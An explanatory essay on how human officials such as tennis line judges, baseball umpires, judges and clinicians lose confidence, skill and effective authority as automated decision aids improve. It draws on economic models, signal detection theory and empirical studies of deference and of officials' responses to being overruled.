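# How the Authority of Human Overseers Erodes as Assistive Automation Improves

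## What authority does an official have, and how can a machine take part of it?

Many officials who judge cases one at a time, such as tennis umpires, bail judges, radiologists and welfare caseworkers, now work alongside automated systems. A system may advise the official, check the official's decision afterwards, or make the decision itself. Better systems often produce more correct outcomes, but they can also change officials' confidence and skill, and how much their judgement counts. Sport gives the clearest evidence of these changes because cameras record the right answer even when no one asks for it. In courts, hospitals and welfare offices, the right answer is often known only later or remains disputed. People who supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems may experience the same changes.

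Tennis line calls show how a machine can take part of an official's authority. Suppose a ball lands 10 mm beyond the baseline, about a seventh of its own width, and the line judge calls it "in". Before 2006, the call usually stood. The chair umpire, who runs the match, could overrule the line judge, but on most surfaces the player who lost out could not challenge the result. In March 2006, a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida, became the first on the men's tour to let players appeal to Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras. Now the player who lost out challenges the call, a screen in the stadium shows where the ball landed, and that player wins the point.

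In tennis, players can challenge a line judge's call and have it reviewed by camera. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits on what this review can correct. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only when they are wrong, so a mistaken call that nobody challenges still stands. And if the line judge wrongly calls "out", the call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and no camera can show how the rally would have continued.

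### Formal and effective authority

The line judge in the second version still has the right to make the call, but that call no longer reliably decides the point. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right under the rules to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. Real authority is also called effective authority, meaning the influence a person's own judgement has on the outcome, regardless of the rules.

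In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them very bad. The boss studies the projects and learns what they are worth with probability *E*, or else learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same facts with probability *e*. The boss picks her own favourite if she knows the facts, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could easily be worse. If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, the boss's judgement determines the choice 30% of the time and the subordinate's 56% of the time, even though the boss could reverse any of the subordinate's proposals. In the remaining 14%, neither knows enough to act. Overload and urgency lower *E* further because both leave the boss less time to study the projects.

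Much of this also applies when the boss is an official and the subordinate is a machine. The official may reject the machine's output but has little reason to when the machine has the better information. Aghion and Tirole's model fits less well where it assumes that the subordinate has interests of his own, which bias his proposals towards what suits him. A camera has no such interests, but an official who defers to it accepts its errors and whatever standard its makers built into it.

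Authority can therefore pass to a machine in two ways. A league or legislature can change the rules to move formal authority. Or the rules can stay the same while the official stops using the authority they give. English football in the 2019–20 season looks like an example of the second, though the adviser there was a human, the video assistant referee (VAR), who watched screens at a remote site. The referee on the pitch could consult a monitor and make the final decision. *This is not a penalty!* (Collins, 2020) reports that referees had done this only once by the start of January 2020 and seemed happy to give up their authority. They hardly used this right, but that does not prove they were deferring to the VAR, because they were advised to use the monitor more only in the middle of that month and may have been following the practice of the time.

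### Collins on why an umpire's call counts

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, gives an umpire's authority two grounds in his 2010 paper *The Philosophy of Umpiring and the Introduction of Decision-Aid Technology*. The first is a better view than other people have, which he calls "epistemological privilege". Stauff (2023) explains in *Transparency and Controversy in Sports* that the referee watches from close by and is trained to classify what happens, which includes learning where to stand. The second ground is the power to make a call count, which Collins calls "ontological authority". Play is a continuous stream of events, and somebody has to turn it into "out" or "not out", "goal" or "no goal".

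An official's better view gives people a reason to believe the call, while the power to make the call binding obliges everyone to play on as if it were right, including those who think it wrong. A spectator sitting level with the baseline may see a particular ball better than the line judge, but still cannot award the point.

Slow-motion television replay gave viewers at home a better view than the official on court. In the abstract of the 2010 paper, on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, Collins argues that the means of sound judgement spread to viewers and commentators, who could now question calls "on good grounds". Crowds had always disputed calls, but mostly from worse positions than the umpire's. Almog and colleagues note that in tennis, Hawk-Eye replays could inform television commentary and expose bad calls before players had any right to challenge them. For a time, then,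 line judges kept the power to make a call count even when millions of people could see that it was wrong.

But replay does not always give the better view. At the end of the 2021 Amstel Gold Race, a one-day cycling event, television pictures seemed to put Tom Pidcock in front. Stauff recounts that some ten minutes later the jury used the official photo finish to give the race to Wout van Aert. The television camera was not quite in line with the finish, and its wide-angle lens distorted the picture. Giving viewers pictures good enough to argue from weakens an official's authority even when the official is right.

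*How should referees use technology in football?* (2010), a news release about Collins's paper, reports his case for a restrained use of technology that serves justice, which he distinguishes from exactness. Justice in his sense requires that viewers not feel they could easily have done better themselves. He developed the argument with Robert Evans and Christopher Higgins in *Bad Call* (2016), whose publisher describes the new technologies as sometimes right and sometimes wrong but always undermining referees and umpires. "Always" seems too strong, because Collins himself, in comments published by Cardiff University, praised cricket for recognising that its ball-tracking has a region of uncertainty. Within that region the umpire's original call stands, so the technology reverses only clear mistakes.

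Football took less care over uncertainty. Collins cites a newspaper's finding that VAR had ruled the Manchester City forward Raheem Sterling offside by 2.4 cm when the margin of error was 13 cm. Broadcast cameras take 50 frames a second, and a player sprinting at ten metres a second covers 20 cm between frames. Because the ball may be played between frames, the player's position at that moment is uncertain by more than the distance in dispute. The ruling still counted. An assisted ruling can thus acquire the umpire's power to make a call count even when the view it is based on is not good enough to justify it.

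How much a machine can take over also depends on whether a call reports a fact or creates one. An essay carried by NHPR, a public radio station in New Hampshire, contrasts two theories of umpiring. In the first, a pitch is a strike or a ball whatever anyone says, and the umpire's job is to find out which, so replacing the umpire with a more accurate machine looks like plain progress. In the second, the umpire's call makes the pitch a strike, so replacing the umpire removes one of the participants in the game.

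Collins's own position depends on the call. He sees little to object to in a device that makes it easier to detect whether a cricket ball touched the bat, because that is a matter of observation. But whether a tackle deserves a penalty is a matter of degree, and the referee has to draw the line by convention. *Why You Don't Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating* (2019), a philosopher's contribution to the same debate, argues that the choice between accurate calls and human officials is a false dilemma, since accuracy depends on the criteria one picks. There is little dispute over the criterion for calling a tennis ball in or out, which is much of the reason tennis yields such clean measurements, but agreeing on the criterion for a penalty or a bail decision is a large part of the difficulty.

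### Three ways to combine an official and a machine

When a machine gives advice before the decision, the official sees its assessment and then decides, as when a judge reads an automated recommendation before setting bail. The judge keeps all the formal authority, so only effective authority can move to the machine. This does seem to happen. Almog and colleagues cite Albright (2026), who found that lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that a recommendation gives the judge some protection from blame if the released person later reoffends.

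In review after the decision, the official decides without seeing the machine's assessment, and a machine or a second official may then reverse the call, which is known as an overturn. Major League Baseball adopted this arrangement in 2026 with the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which uses camera tracking to determine whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate in which a pitch counts as a strike. The umpire calls the pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately contest the call by tapping the helmet. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that three parties hold authority under this system. The umpire judges every pitch, the players choose which calls go to review, and the system's ruling on those calls is final, so some of the authority the umpire loses goes to the players.

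Under full automation, the machine makes every call and the official announces or administers it. The Korea Baseball Organization has used ABS this way throughout its league since 2024. The umpire still stands behind the plate but has neither formal nor effective authority over balls and strikes.

### Threshold and sensitivity

An official's calls can change for two reasons, which a simple count of mistakes mixes together but signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgement under uncertainty, separates. One is a change in sensitivity, which is how well the official tells the two kinds of case apart. The other is a change in the decision threshold, or criterion, which is the point at which the official switches from one call to the other.

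Suppose a line judge faces 200 close balls, of which 100 landed in and 100 landed out. Each ball leaves the judge with a noisy impression of where it fell, on a scale from "clearly in" to "clearly out". The impressions average −1 for balls that landed in and +1 for balls that landed out, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the judge's sensitivity. The judge calls "out" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold on this scale.

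| Line judge | Out balls called "out" | In balls called "out" | Total mistakes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 32 | 2 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 69 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 38 | 2 |
| Threshold at 0, sharper eye | 93 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 14 | 3 |

The judge is more reluctant to call "out" in the second row than in the first, but sees equally well in both. Mistaken "out" calls fall from 16 to 7, while mistaken "in" calls rise from 16 to 31. The judge sees better only in the third row.

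A researcher can calculate the judge's sensitivity and threshold from the calls. Let *H* be the share of out balls that the judge calls "out", *F* the share of in balls that the judge calls "out", and *z* the function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the threshold is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. In the second row, *z*(*H*) is about 0.5 and *z*(*F*) is about −1.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0.5.

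Total mistakes rose when the threshold moved, but that result depends on how many balls landed in and how many landed out. If 150 of the 200 had landed in and 50 out, the same move would have cut mistakes from 32 to about 25. An official's total can therefore rise or fall with no change in skill.

In tennis, Almog and colleagues found that officials called more marginal balls "in" once players could challenge, with no sign of lower accuracy overall. Lee and colleagues separate threshold from sensitivity in baseball by estimating where an umpire's calls switch from ball to strike at each edge of the strike zone, and how sharply they switch. The location of the switch reflects the threshold, and its sharpness reflects sensitivity. In 2026 the location moved towards the machine's zone, while the sharpness largely kept to its earlier trend.

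### Measuring confidence, skill and effective authority

The most direct way to measure an official's confidence is to ask, right after a call and before any replay, how likely the call is to be correct. If the official is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 calls rated at 90% will be correct. Hesitation and requests for help are indirect signs of low confidence. The calls themselves are poor evidence of confidence. A line judge who starts calling more balls "in" may have begun to doubt what he sees. He may also be sure of what he sees but want to avoid the argument that follows when a machine reverses an "out" call and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it.

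Measuring skill requires a different test, which compares the official's sensitivity on cases judged without help, at a similar level of difficulty, before and after the machine arrives. The researcher needs the official's initial calls, because an official who guesses at random will look perfect in the corrected record if the reviewer is perfect. Almog and colleagues had to reconstruct the initial calls from challenge records and video, and they could compare the two periods only because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball locations at some tournaments before challenges began. Such a comparison is seldom possible in courts, because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

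Effective authority is the hardest of the three to measure, because an official who agrees with a machine may or may not be deferring to it. Suppose a caseworker decides 100 claims with a machine's advice, and her own opinion would have matched the advice on 90 of them. On the other 10, she keeps her own view twice and follows the machine eight times. Her opinion made a difference in only two of the ten cases where it could have, even though her final decisions match her unaided opinion in 92 of the 100. To find this out, someone has to record her opinion before she sees the advice.

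When a machine reviews an official's decisions after they are made, the obvious measure of lost authority is how often it overturns them. In baseball, Lee and colleagues counted 4,525 overturns in 1,974 games, a little over two per game. That figure leaves out calls that players could have had overturned but didn't challenge. It also leaves out the authority an umpire loses by learning to predict the machine and calling pitches to match. Few of that umpire's calls will be overturned, but they no longer follow the umpire's own standard.

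None of the three measures can stand in for the others. When Korean baseball automated its strike zone, umpires immediately lost all effective authority over balls and strikes, though they could presumably see pitches as well as before. A tennis official whom Hawk-Eye has just reversed in front of a full stadium may feel much less sure of the next call, though no less able to judge it correctly. Skill can also decline while authority and confidence stay the same. A doctor who has read scans with a machine's help for years may read them worse alone than she once did, yet override the machine as often and as confidently as ever, because she never has to work without it.

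## Why does an official's influence shrink as the machine gets more accurate?

An official can lose influence because the machine beside her has improved, even if she judges as well as ever. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a call has only two possible answers, such as "ball" or "strike", and the official is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

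When the two agree, it doesn't matter whose call counts. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The official is right and the machine wrong with probability *h*(1 − *m*), and the reverse happens with probability *m*(1 − *h*). The official is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)]

Let *h* be 0.93, close to the 94% of pitches that Major League Baseball estimates its umpires call correctly, according to the journalist Bryan Walsh (2026). Over 1,000 cases, the formula gives these results:

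| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Official right | Official's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 156 | 93 | 60% |
| 99% | 79 | 9.3 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 71 | 0.9 | 1.3% |

The official is equally accurate in all three rows. When she disagrees with the 90% machine, she should trust her own judgment, but if she did the same with the 99% machine, she would be wrong about seven times in eight. Once *m* exceeds *h*, the machine is more likely than she is to be right when they disagree. After that, each tenfold cut in the machine's error rate cuts her odds of being right in a disagreement roughly tenfold.

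The number of disagreements barely falls between the last two rows, because almost all of them now come from her own mistakes. If she handles 100 cases a day with the 99.9% accurate machine, she will disagree with it about seven times a day but be right only about once every eleven days, or once in about 76 disagreements. Even an official who starts out determined to think for herself would learn from this to defer to the machine.

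The rule "follow whoever is more often right" treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and often they aren't. A doctor may sensibly override a machine that is probably right if a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If the machine has a 12% chance of being wrong, overriding it is worthwhile when letting a machine error through is at least seven and a half times as bad as a mistaken override. If the chance is 1.3%, letting the error through has to be about 75 times as bad.

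### Shared errors and private knowledge

Real errors are often not independent. A radiologist and a program trained on radiologists' past readings may both miss the same faint fracture, and because they agree, nothing alerts anyone to the mistake. The 99% machine gets ten cases in 1,000 wrong. If errors were independent, the official in the table would get 9.3 of those ten right. If she got only five right, the share of disagreements in which she is correct would fall from 12% to 7%.

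*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical studies that can be used to check the formula. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. On knee scans, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the machine 80%, so the formula predicts that the radiologists would be right in 44% of disagreements. They were right in 223 of 507, which is 44%. On heart tracings, the formula predicts 38%, but the clinicians were right in only 83 of 256 disagreements, or 32%. Clinician and machine were both wrong on 169 of the 840 readings, compared with about 103 if their errors had been independent.

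The official can also tend to be right where the machine is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an expected gain from the machine's predictions. But to use this difference, the official still has to be able to tell which disagreements she is right about. Even if she were right on all ten of the 99% machine's errors, she would be right in only ten of 80 disagreements, because the other 70 would be her own mistakes.

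An official can be right to overrule even an accurate machine when he has information it lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Popular Science's *Will baseball ever replace umpires with robots?* describes a similar case in minor-league trials of full automation, where the umpire announced the machine's calls and intervened only on obvious errors, such as a pitch that bounced across the plate.

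Suppose the official has this kind of evidence in five of 1,000 cases and it is right in four of them. If she overrides the 99% machine only in those five cases, correct decisions rise from 990 to 993. If she follows her own judgment in every disagreement, they fall to 930. However much she knows, she can only improve on cases the machine gets wrong, and a 90% machine gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, while a 99.9% machine gets one wrong.

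According to Campagner and his co-authors, a person working with a more accurate machine outperforms the machine alone only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it. This assumes that the final decision follows the two assessments whenever they agree. The pair outperformed both of its members in three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians working alone were more accurate than the machine. In one of them, endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions scored 77% alone and 80% with the machine, which scored 73% alone.

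In the other four studies, the pair did worse than the machine alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians deferred too little. In all four studies, clinicians kept their own view in most disagreements and would have scored higher by giving way more often. On the knee scans, the radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 440 of the 507 disagreements and were right in only 202 of those. They had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, which may have made it harder to abandon. Whatever the reason, people do not automatically give up influence as fast as they should under the formula.

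People may also misjudge how much the machine's advice adds. A doctor who has read a test result may treat an AI recommendation as new evidence when the system relied on the same result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of this double counting. When the evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse and a better one improves them, but once the AI is good enough, it should decide alone. When the evidence overlaps heavily, pairing the doctor with the AI is never the best option, however accurate the AI is. In every version of the model, full automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not.

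### What a reliable machine does to attention and effort

The formula holds the official's accuracy fixed, but in practice, working beside a reliable machine may lower that accuracy. The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automated these systems because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left the operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed.

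In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automated systems effectively. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Asking operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system.

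Taking over is also hard, partly because skills fade without practice. Another reason is that someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have a feel for what the process is doing when the alarm sounds. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

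Bainbridge's strongest point concerns authority more than attention. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The vigilance problem applies less to a baseball umpire who still has to judge every pitch than to an official who only watches a machine judge them.

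An official may put in less effort as the machine improves, even if he remains attentive. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate by giving the boss an AI to do her research. The AI identifies the best project with probability *E*. An employee can also investigate, and the harder he works, the more likely he is to find out what the projects are worth. But his work makes less difference to the outcome when the AI is likely to find an answer anyway.

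Suppose the employee's cost of effort is *e*²/2, where *e* is his chance of finding out, and he values his own favourite project at 1 and the boss's at 0.8. If the AI succeeds half the time, he chooses an *e* of 0.6 when he has the final say and 0.5 when the AI has it. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, those figures drop to 0.28 and 0.1. Formal authority gives him a reason to keep investigating, but that reason weakens as the AI improves.

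The boss can end up worse off for having the AI. Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 0.8 to the boss, her own favourite is worth 1, and the AI has the final say. Without the AI, the employee investigates fully and the boss gets 0.8. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, she gets only 0.69, and she benefits from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best it could build. In their basic model, however, the AI either finds the right answer or offers none, so the employee fills gaps and never has to catch a mistake. The result also matters most where investigating takes effort, so it matters more for a caseworker, who can decide not to open a long file, than for an umpire behind the plate, who has little comparable effort to save.

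### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

Fabrizio Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

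He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight more in their assigned condition, with feedback after each. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages of the recruiters without AI.

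| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The recruiters followed better systems more often, as the deference formula predicts. Those with the 75% system also spent about one and a half times as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 85% system spent no longer than the unassisted group. The difference in time between the 75% and 85% groups is statistically clear, but the difference in clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, is not.

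His best-known claim, that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions, rests on weaker evidence. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The result is close to significant (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He notes that the instructions for the two systems differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. They said that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some".

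He also points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate system would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, but they scored about 74%. Even with a system they knew to be almost perfect, recruiters rejected about 15% of the recommendations. They seem to have erred both by putting in less work with the better system and by still overriding it too often. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, found similar reluctance in a fraud-detection task with 36 participants, who systematically followed the system only when they knew it was 100% reliable. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the small sample was split into four groups.

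### Blame for going against the machine

Officials also have to think about how a mistake will look afterwards. An official who wrongly overrides a machine has rejected the right answer when it was in front of her. If she follows the machine and it is wrong, she can say she used the system her employer gave her, much as a judge can point to a bail recommendation.

Suppose an official gets three times as much blame for wrongly overriding the machine as for wrongly accepting its decision. If she wants to avoid blame, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure she is right. With the 90% accurate machine in the first table, she is right in 60% of disagreements, so she defers even though her judgement is better than the machine's. If she always defers, correct decisions fall from 930 in 1,000 to 900.

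A better machine makes the pressure harder to resist. An official who overrode the 99% machine in every disagreement would have about 69 failed overrides for every nine successful ones, and a supervisor reviewing that record would have reason to tell her to stop. The same record could discourage her from the few overrides for which she had good evidence. Following the machine protects an official from blame most when outsiders cannot easily see that it was wrong. An umpire who announced a strike on a pitch that everyone had seen bounce would get little protection from saying that the system called it.

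### Can shared authority last?

Walsh thinks dividing authority between a person and a better machine is unstable. In Vox's *What baseball’s “robot umpires” tell us about the future of work* (2026), published as the first Major League season with ABS challenges began, he grants that the challenge system looks like an ideal compromise. But he argues that once baseball accepts the machine as the final authority on whether a call is right, it has given up the case for having a human make the call at all.

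Savard (2025), in *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System*, expects baseball's challenge system to give way to full automation, under pressure from legal sports betting and demands for fairness. He cites tennis as a precedent: after years of letting players challenge calls, the US Open began replacing its line judges with cameras in 2020, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025. He names collective bargaining and resistance from players as obstacles.

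Walsh's argument needs another premise, that the machine can judge every case. A supreme court has the last word on the law, but trial judges still have a purpose because it cannot hear every case. Baseball's cameras, however, can judge every pitch, and do so more accurately than the umpire. If accuracy were all that mattered, Walsh would be right about balls and strikes. His argument would be weaker for football penalties or bail decisions, where people disagree about what an accurate call would be.

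His claim that automation tends not to be reversed fits tennis better than baseball. The minor leagues had already tried having the machine call every pitch, but the major leagues then adopted the more limited challenge system. Challenges appeal partly because they add a contest of judgement between player and umpire. Four days into the season, a batter's ill-judged, emotional challenge led to the first ejection of a manager for arguing about a robot's decision (404 Media, 2026). A league that sells entertainment may want to keep such moments. A hospital has no comparable reason to keep human error in its diagnoses, but patients may want a person to be responsible for those diagnoses. Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept such systems without them.

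Accuracy is another reason to keep the human. An official who judges independently provides a check on the machine even if she loses nearly every disagreement. In the first table, she disagrees with the 99% machine on 79 cases in 1,000. If a fault cut the machine's accuracy to 90%, disagreements would rise to 156, far more than chance could explain. People could see from this increase that something had gone wrong without knowing who was right in any single case.

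An umpire can serve as a check on the machine only if she keeps making her own calls. Walsh cites the baseball reporter Jayson Stark's account of umpires in Triple-A, the highest minor league, who grew tired of public reversals and began calling pitches the way they thought the machine would. If the machine's strike zone drifted slowly, umpires who learned from their overturns would drift with it, and the number of disagreements might never rise noticeably.

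## Do officials judge differently when a machine can overrule them?

Stark's account of the Triple-A umpires is anecdotal, but tennis lets researchers measure how officials respond to being overruled. Almog and colleagues found that officials shifted towards calling close balls "in". As a result, they mistakenly called more out balls "in" and fewer in balls "out". They also did worse on the closest serves.

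### How a challenge works

Players now get slightly more challenges than they did at Key Biscayne, where they had two per set plus one in a tie-break and could not carry over unused ones, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The International Tennis Federation's *2026 Rules of Tennis* allow three wrong challenges per set plus one in the tie-break. A player can challenge the shot that ended the point, or stop during a rally and challenge immediately. If the camera review is inconclusive, the original call stands. Otherwise, the review's result is final.

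Officials learn of their mistakes quickly and in front of a crowd. The Independent's *Jury still out on Hawk-Eye after first court case* describes an early challenge that took less than ten seconds. Sports Illustrated (2006) reported that officials at Key Biscayne were right on about two thirds of the challenged calls. Players very rarely used up their challenges, so officials had to expect that almost any close call could go to review.

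### Recovering the original calls

Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed before and after challenges began, but not what the officials called, so Almog and colleagues inferred the calls from what happened next. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, or the players hit at least three more shots, the officials must have treated it as "in". If every shot landed in and the player who hit last lost the point, someone must have wrongly called "out". A second serve after a first serve that landed in indicates the same mistake. For the period after challenges began, the researchers also used challenge records to recover the original calls that review had reversed.

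They checked these rules against video of 43 matches. The rule about second serves was the least reliable, but 36 of the 43 points it picked out were still real mistakes. Some of the other seven were serves that clipped the net and had to be replayed, which look the same as mistakes in the data. The other three rules were right at least 92% of the time.

The sample covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, with 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. Most line calls are easy. Before review was introduced, officials got only 0.6% of all bounces wrong, but they missed 14% of those within 100 mm of a line and 33% of those within 20 mm. The analysis therefore focuses on the 16,812 bounces within 100 mm, including 3,316 within 20 mm.

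### The move towards "in"

Before review was introduced, officials tended to call the closest balls out. Within 20 mm of the line, they called "out" on about 40% of the balls that had landed in, and "in" on about 25% of those that had landed out. This may be partly perceptual. Almog and colleagues cite Whitney and colleagues (2008), who found the same tendency at Wimbledon in 2007 and linked it to experiments in which people see a moving object as further along its path than it is.

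Once players could challenge calls, officials called 49% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line "in", up from 43%. The share of out balls they mistakenly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share of in balls they mistakenly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

Tennis's rules for correcting mistaken calls give officials a reason to prefer calling balls "in". Reversing an "in" call settles the point, but after reversing an "out" call, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Under the Swedish Tennis Association's *Procedures ELC Lite systems* (2023), the decision depends on whether the opponent had "a play" on the ball. A player who was stretching for the ball when the call came may insist he would have reached it, and Almog and colleagues note that such rulings have repeatedly infuriated one player or the other.

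Clay courts gave officials a similar incentive without cameras, because the ball leaves a mark. An official could call a doubtful ball "in" and let the receiving player, who was standing near the mark, ask for an inspection. This was one reason the researchers left clay tournaments out of their comparison.

Officials trying to avoid arguments might take the most care with famous players. An earlier, 2024 version of the study has some weak evidence of this. When top-ten players met lower-ranked opponents, the share of closest balls that officials called "in" rose from 46% to 50.3% for the top players and from 44.8% to 47% for their opponents. The top players gained mainly from fewer wrong "out" calls, and their opponents from more wrong "in" calls. But the differences were small, and neither group clearly gained more overall.

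Officials also changed their calls during matches. After an overturn, they shifted towards avoiding the kind of mistake that review had just exposed. Differences between tournaments can't explain this shift, because the comparison is between calls at the same tournament, in the same year and between the same players. But the official who was overruled may not be the one who changed, since several line judges work each match and the data don't identify them. Baseball umpires respond to overturns in a similar way.

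However, this reaction can't easily explain the overall move towards "in". Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 297 mistaken "in" calls and 192 mistaken "out" calls, so officials who only avoided whatever mistake review had last corrected would, if anything, have moved towards "out". The move makes more sense if officials mind a reversed "out" call more than a reversed "in" call. Alternatively, officials may have gradually learned from the replays, including those that upheld a call, that they had been seeing balls as farther out than they were.

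### Did officials take less care?

Almog and colleagues found little support for the concern that workers will treat correction by a machine as a "safety net" and try less hard to avoid mistakes. On balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials made 1.1 fewer mistakes per 100 calls after review was introduced, once the researchers adjusted for factors such as distance from the line and ball speed. With a standard error of 0.8 points, this improvement isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2.7 fewer mistakes per 100 calls to 0.5 more. If officials did become less careful, the effect on their accuracy was probably small.

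The raw counts show the same pattern. For all balls within 100 mm, the formulas from signal detection theory give a sensitivity of 2.19 before review and 2.30 after. The threshold moves from −0.06 to 0.04, so officials became a little more reluctant to call "out". These figures are only a rough description because they mix easy and hard balls.

Officials' mistake rate rose only on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, by about seven percentage points from a starting rate of about 32%. On other shots that landed this close, it fell by about three points, which could easily be chance. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, it fell by about two points on both serves and other shots.

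Among close balls, serves averaged 156 km/h and other shots 82 km/h, but officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. They were probably already concentrating hard on serves. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), an article from the business school where two of the researchers worked, suggests that they had little attention left to add. On other shots, the threat of a challenge could still make them more alert.

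That could explain why serve calls did not improve, but not why they got worse. The 2024 version of the study attributed the extra mistakes to officials' shift towards calling balls "in". But officials had started with a lean towards "out", and if this was true of serves too, a modest shift the other way should have balanced the two kinds of mistake without adding to the total. Perhaps officials worried about being overruled really did see the fastest balls less well. The increase may also be due to chance. If review had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about one time in fifty, and these serves were one of four groups the researchers examined.

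Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a skilled official may be able to try less hard without making more mistakes. *The Effects of Real-Time Feedback on Effort and Performance*, a study of professional football referees, reports some evidence that experienced referees put in less effort when they received feedback during the match, but their initial decisions were no worse. Tennis officials could also have put in less effort on easy balls without changing their error rate.

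### What review is worth when officials respond to it

Even with review in place, most mistakes stood. Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected only 489 of the officials' 1,769 initial mistakes, or 28%. A tournament deciding whether to pay for such a system might take the mistakes its officials make now and work out how many of them review would catch. Almog and colleagues show how this can mislead, because officials who know about the review make different mistakes. Their counts give the following rates per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line:

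| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, initial calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Corrected on review | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Left after review | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Left if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |

The last row is calculated from the mistakes officials made before review, assuming that players would have had the same share corrected (34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls). The corrected mistakes don't quite add up because of rounding.

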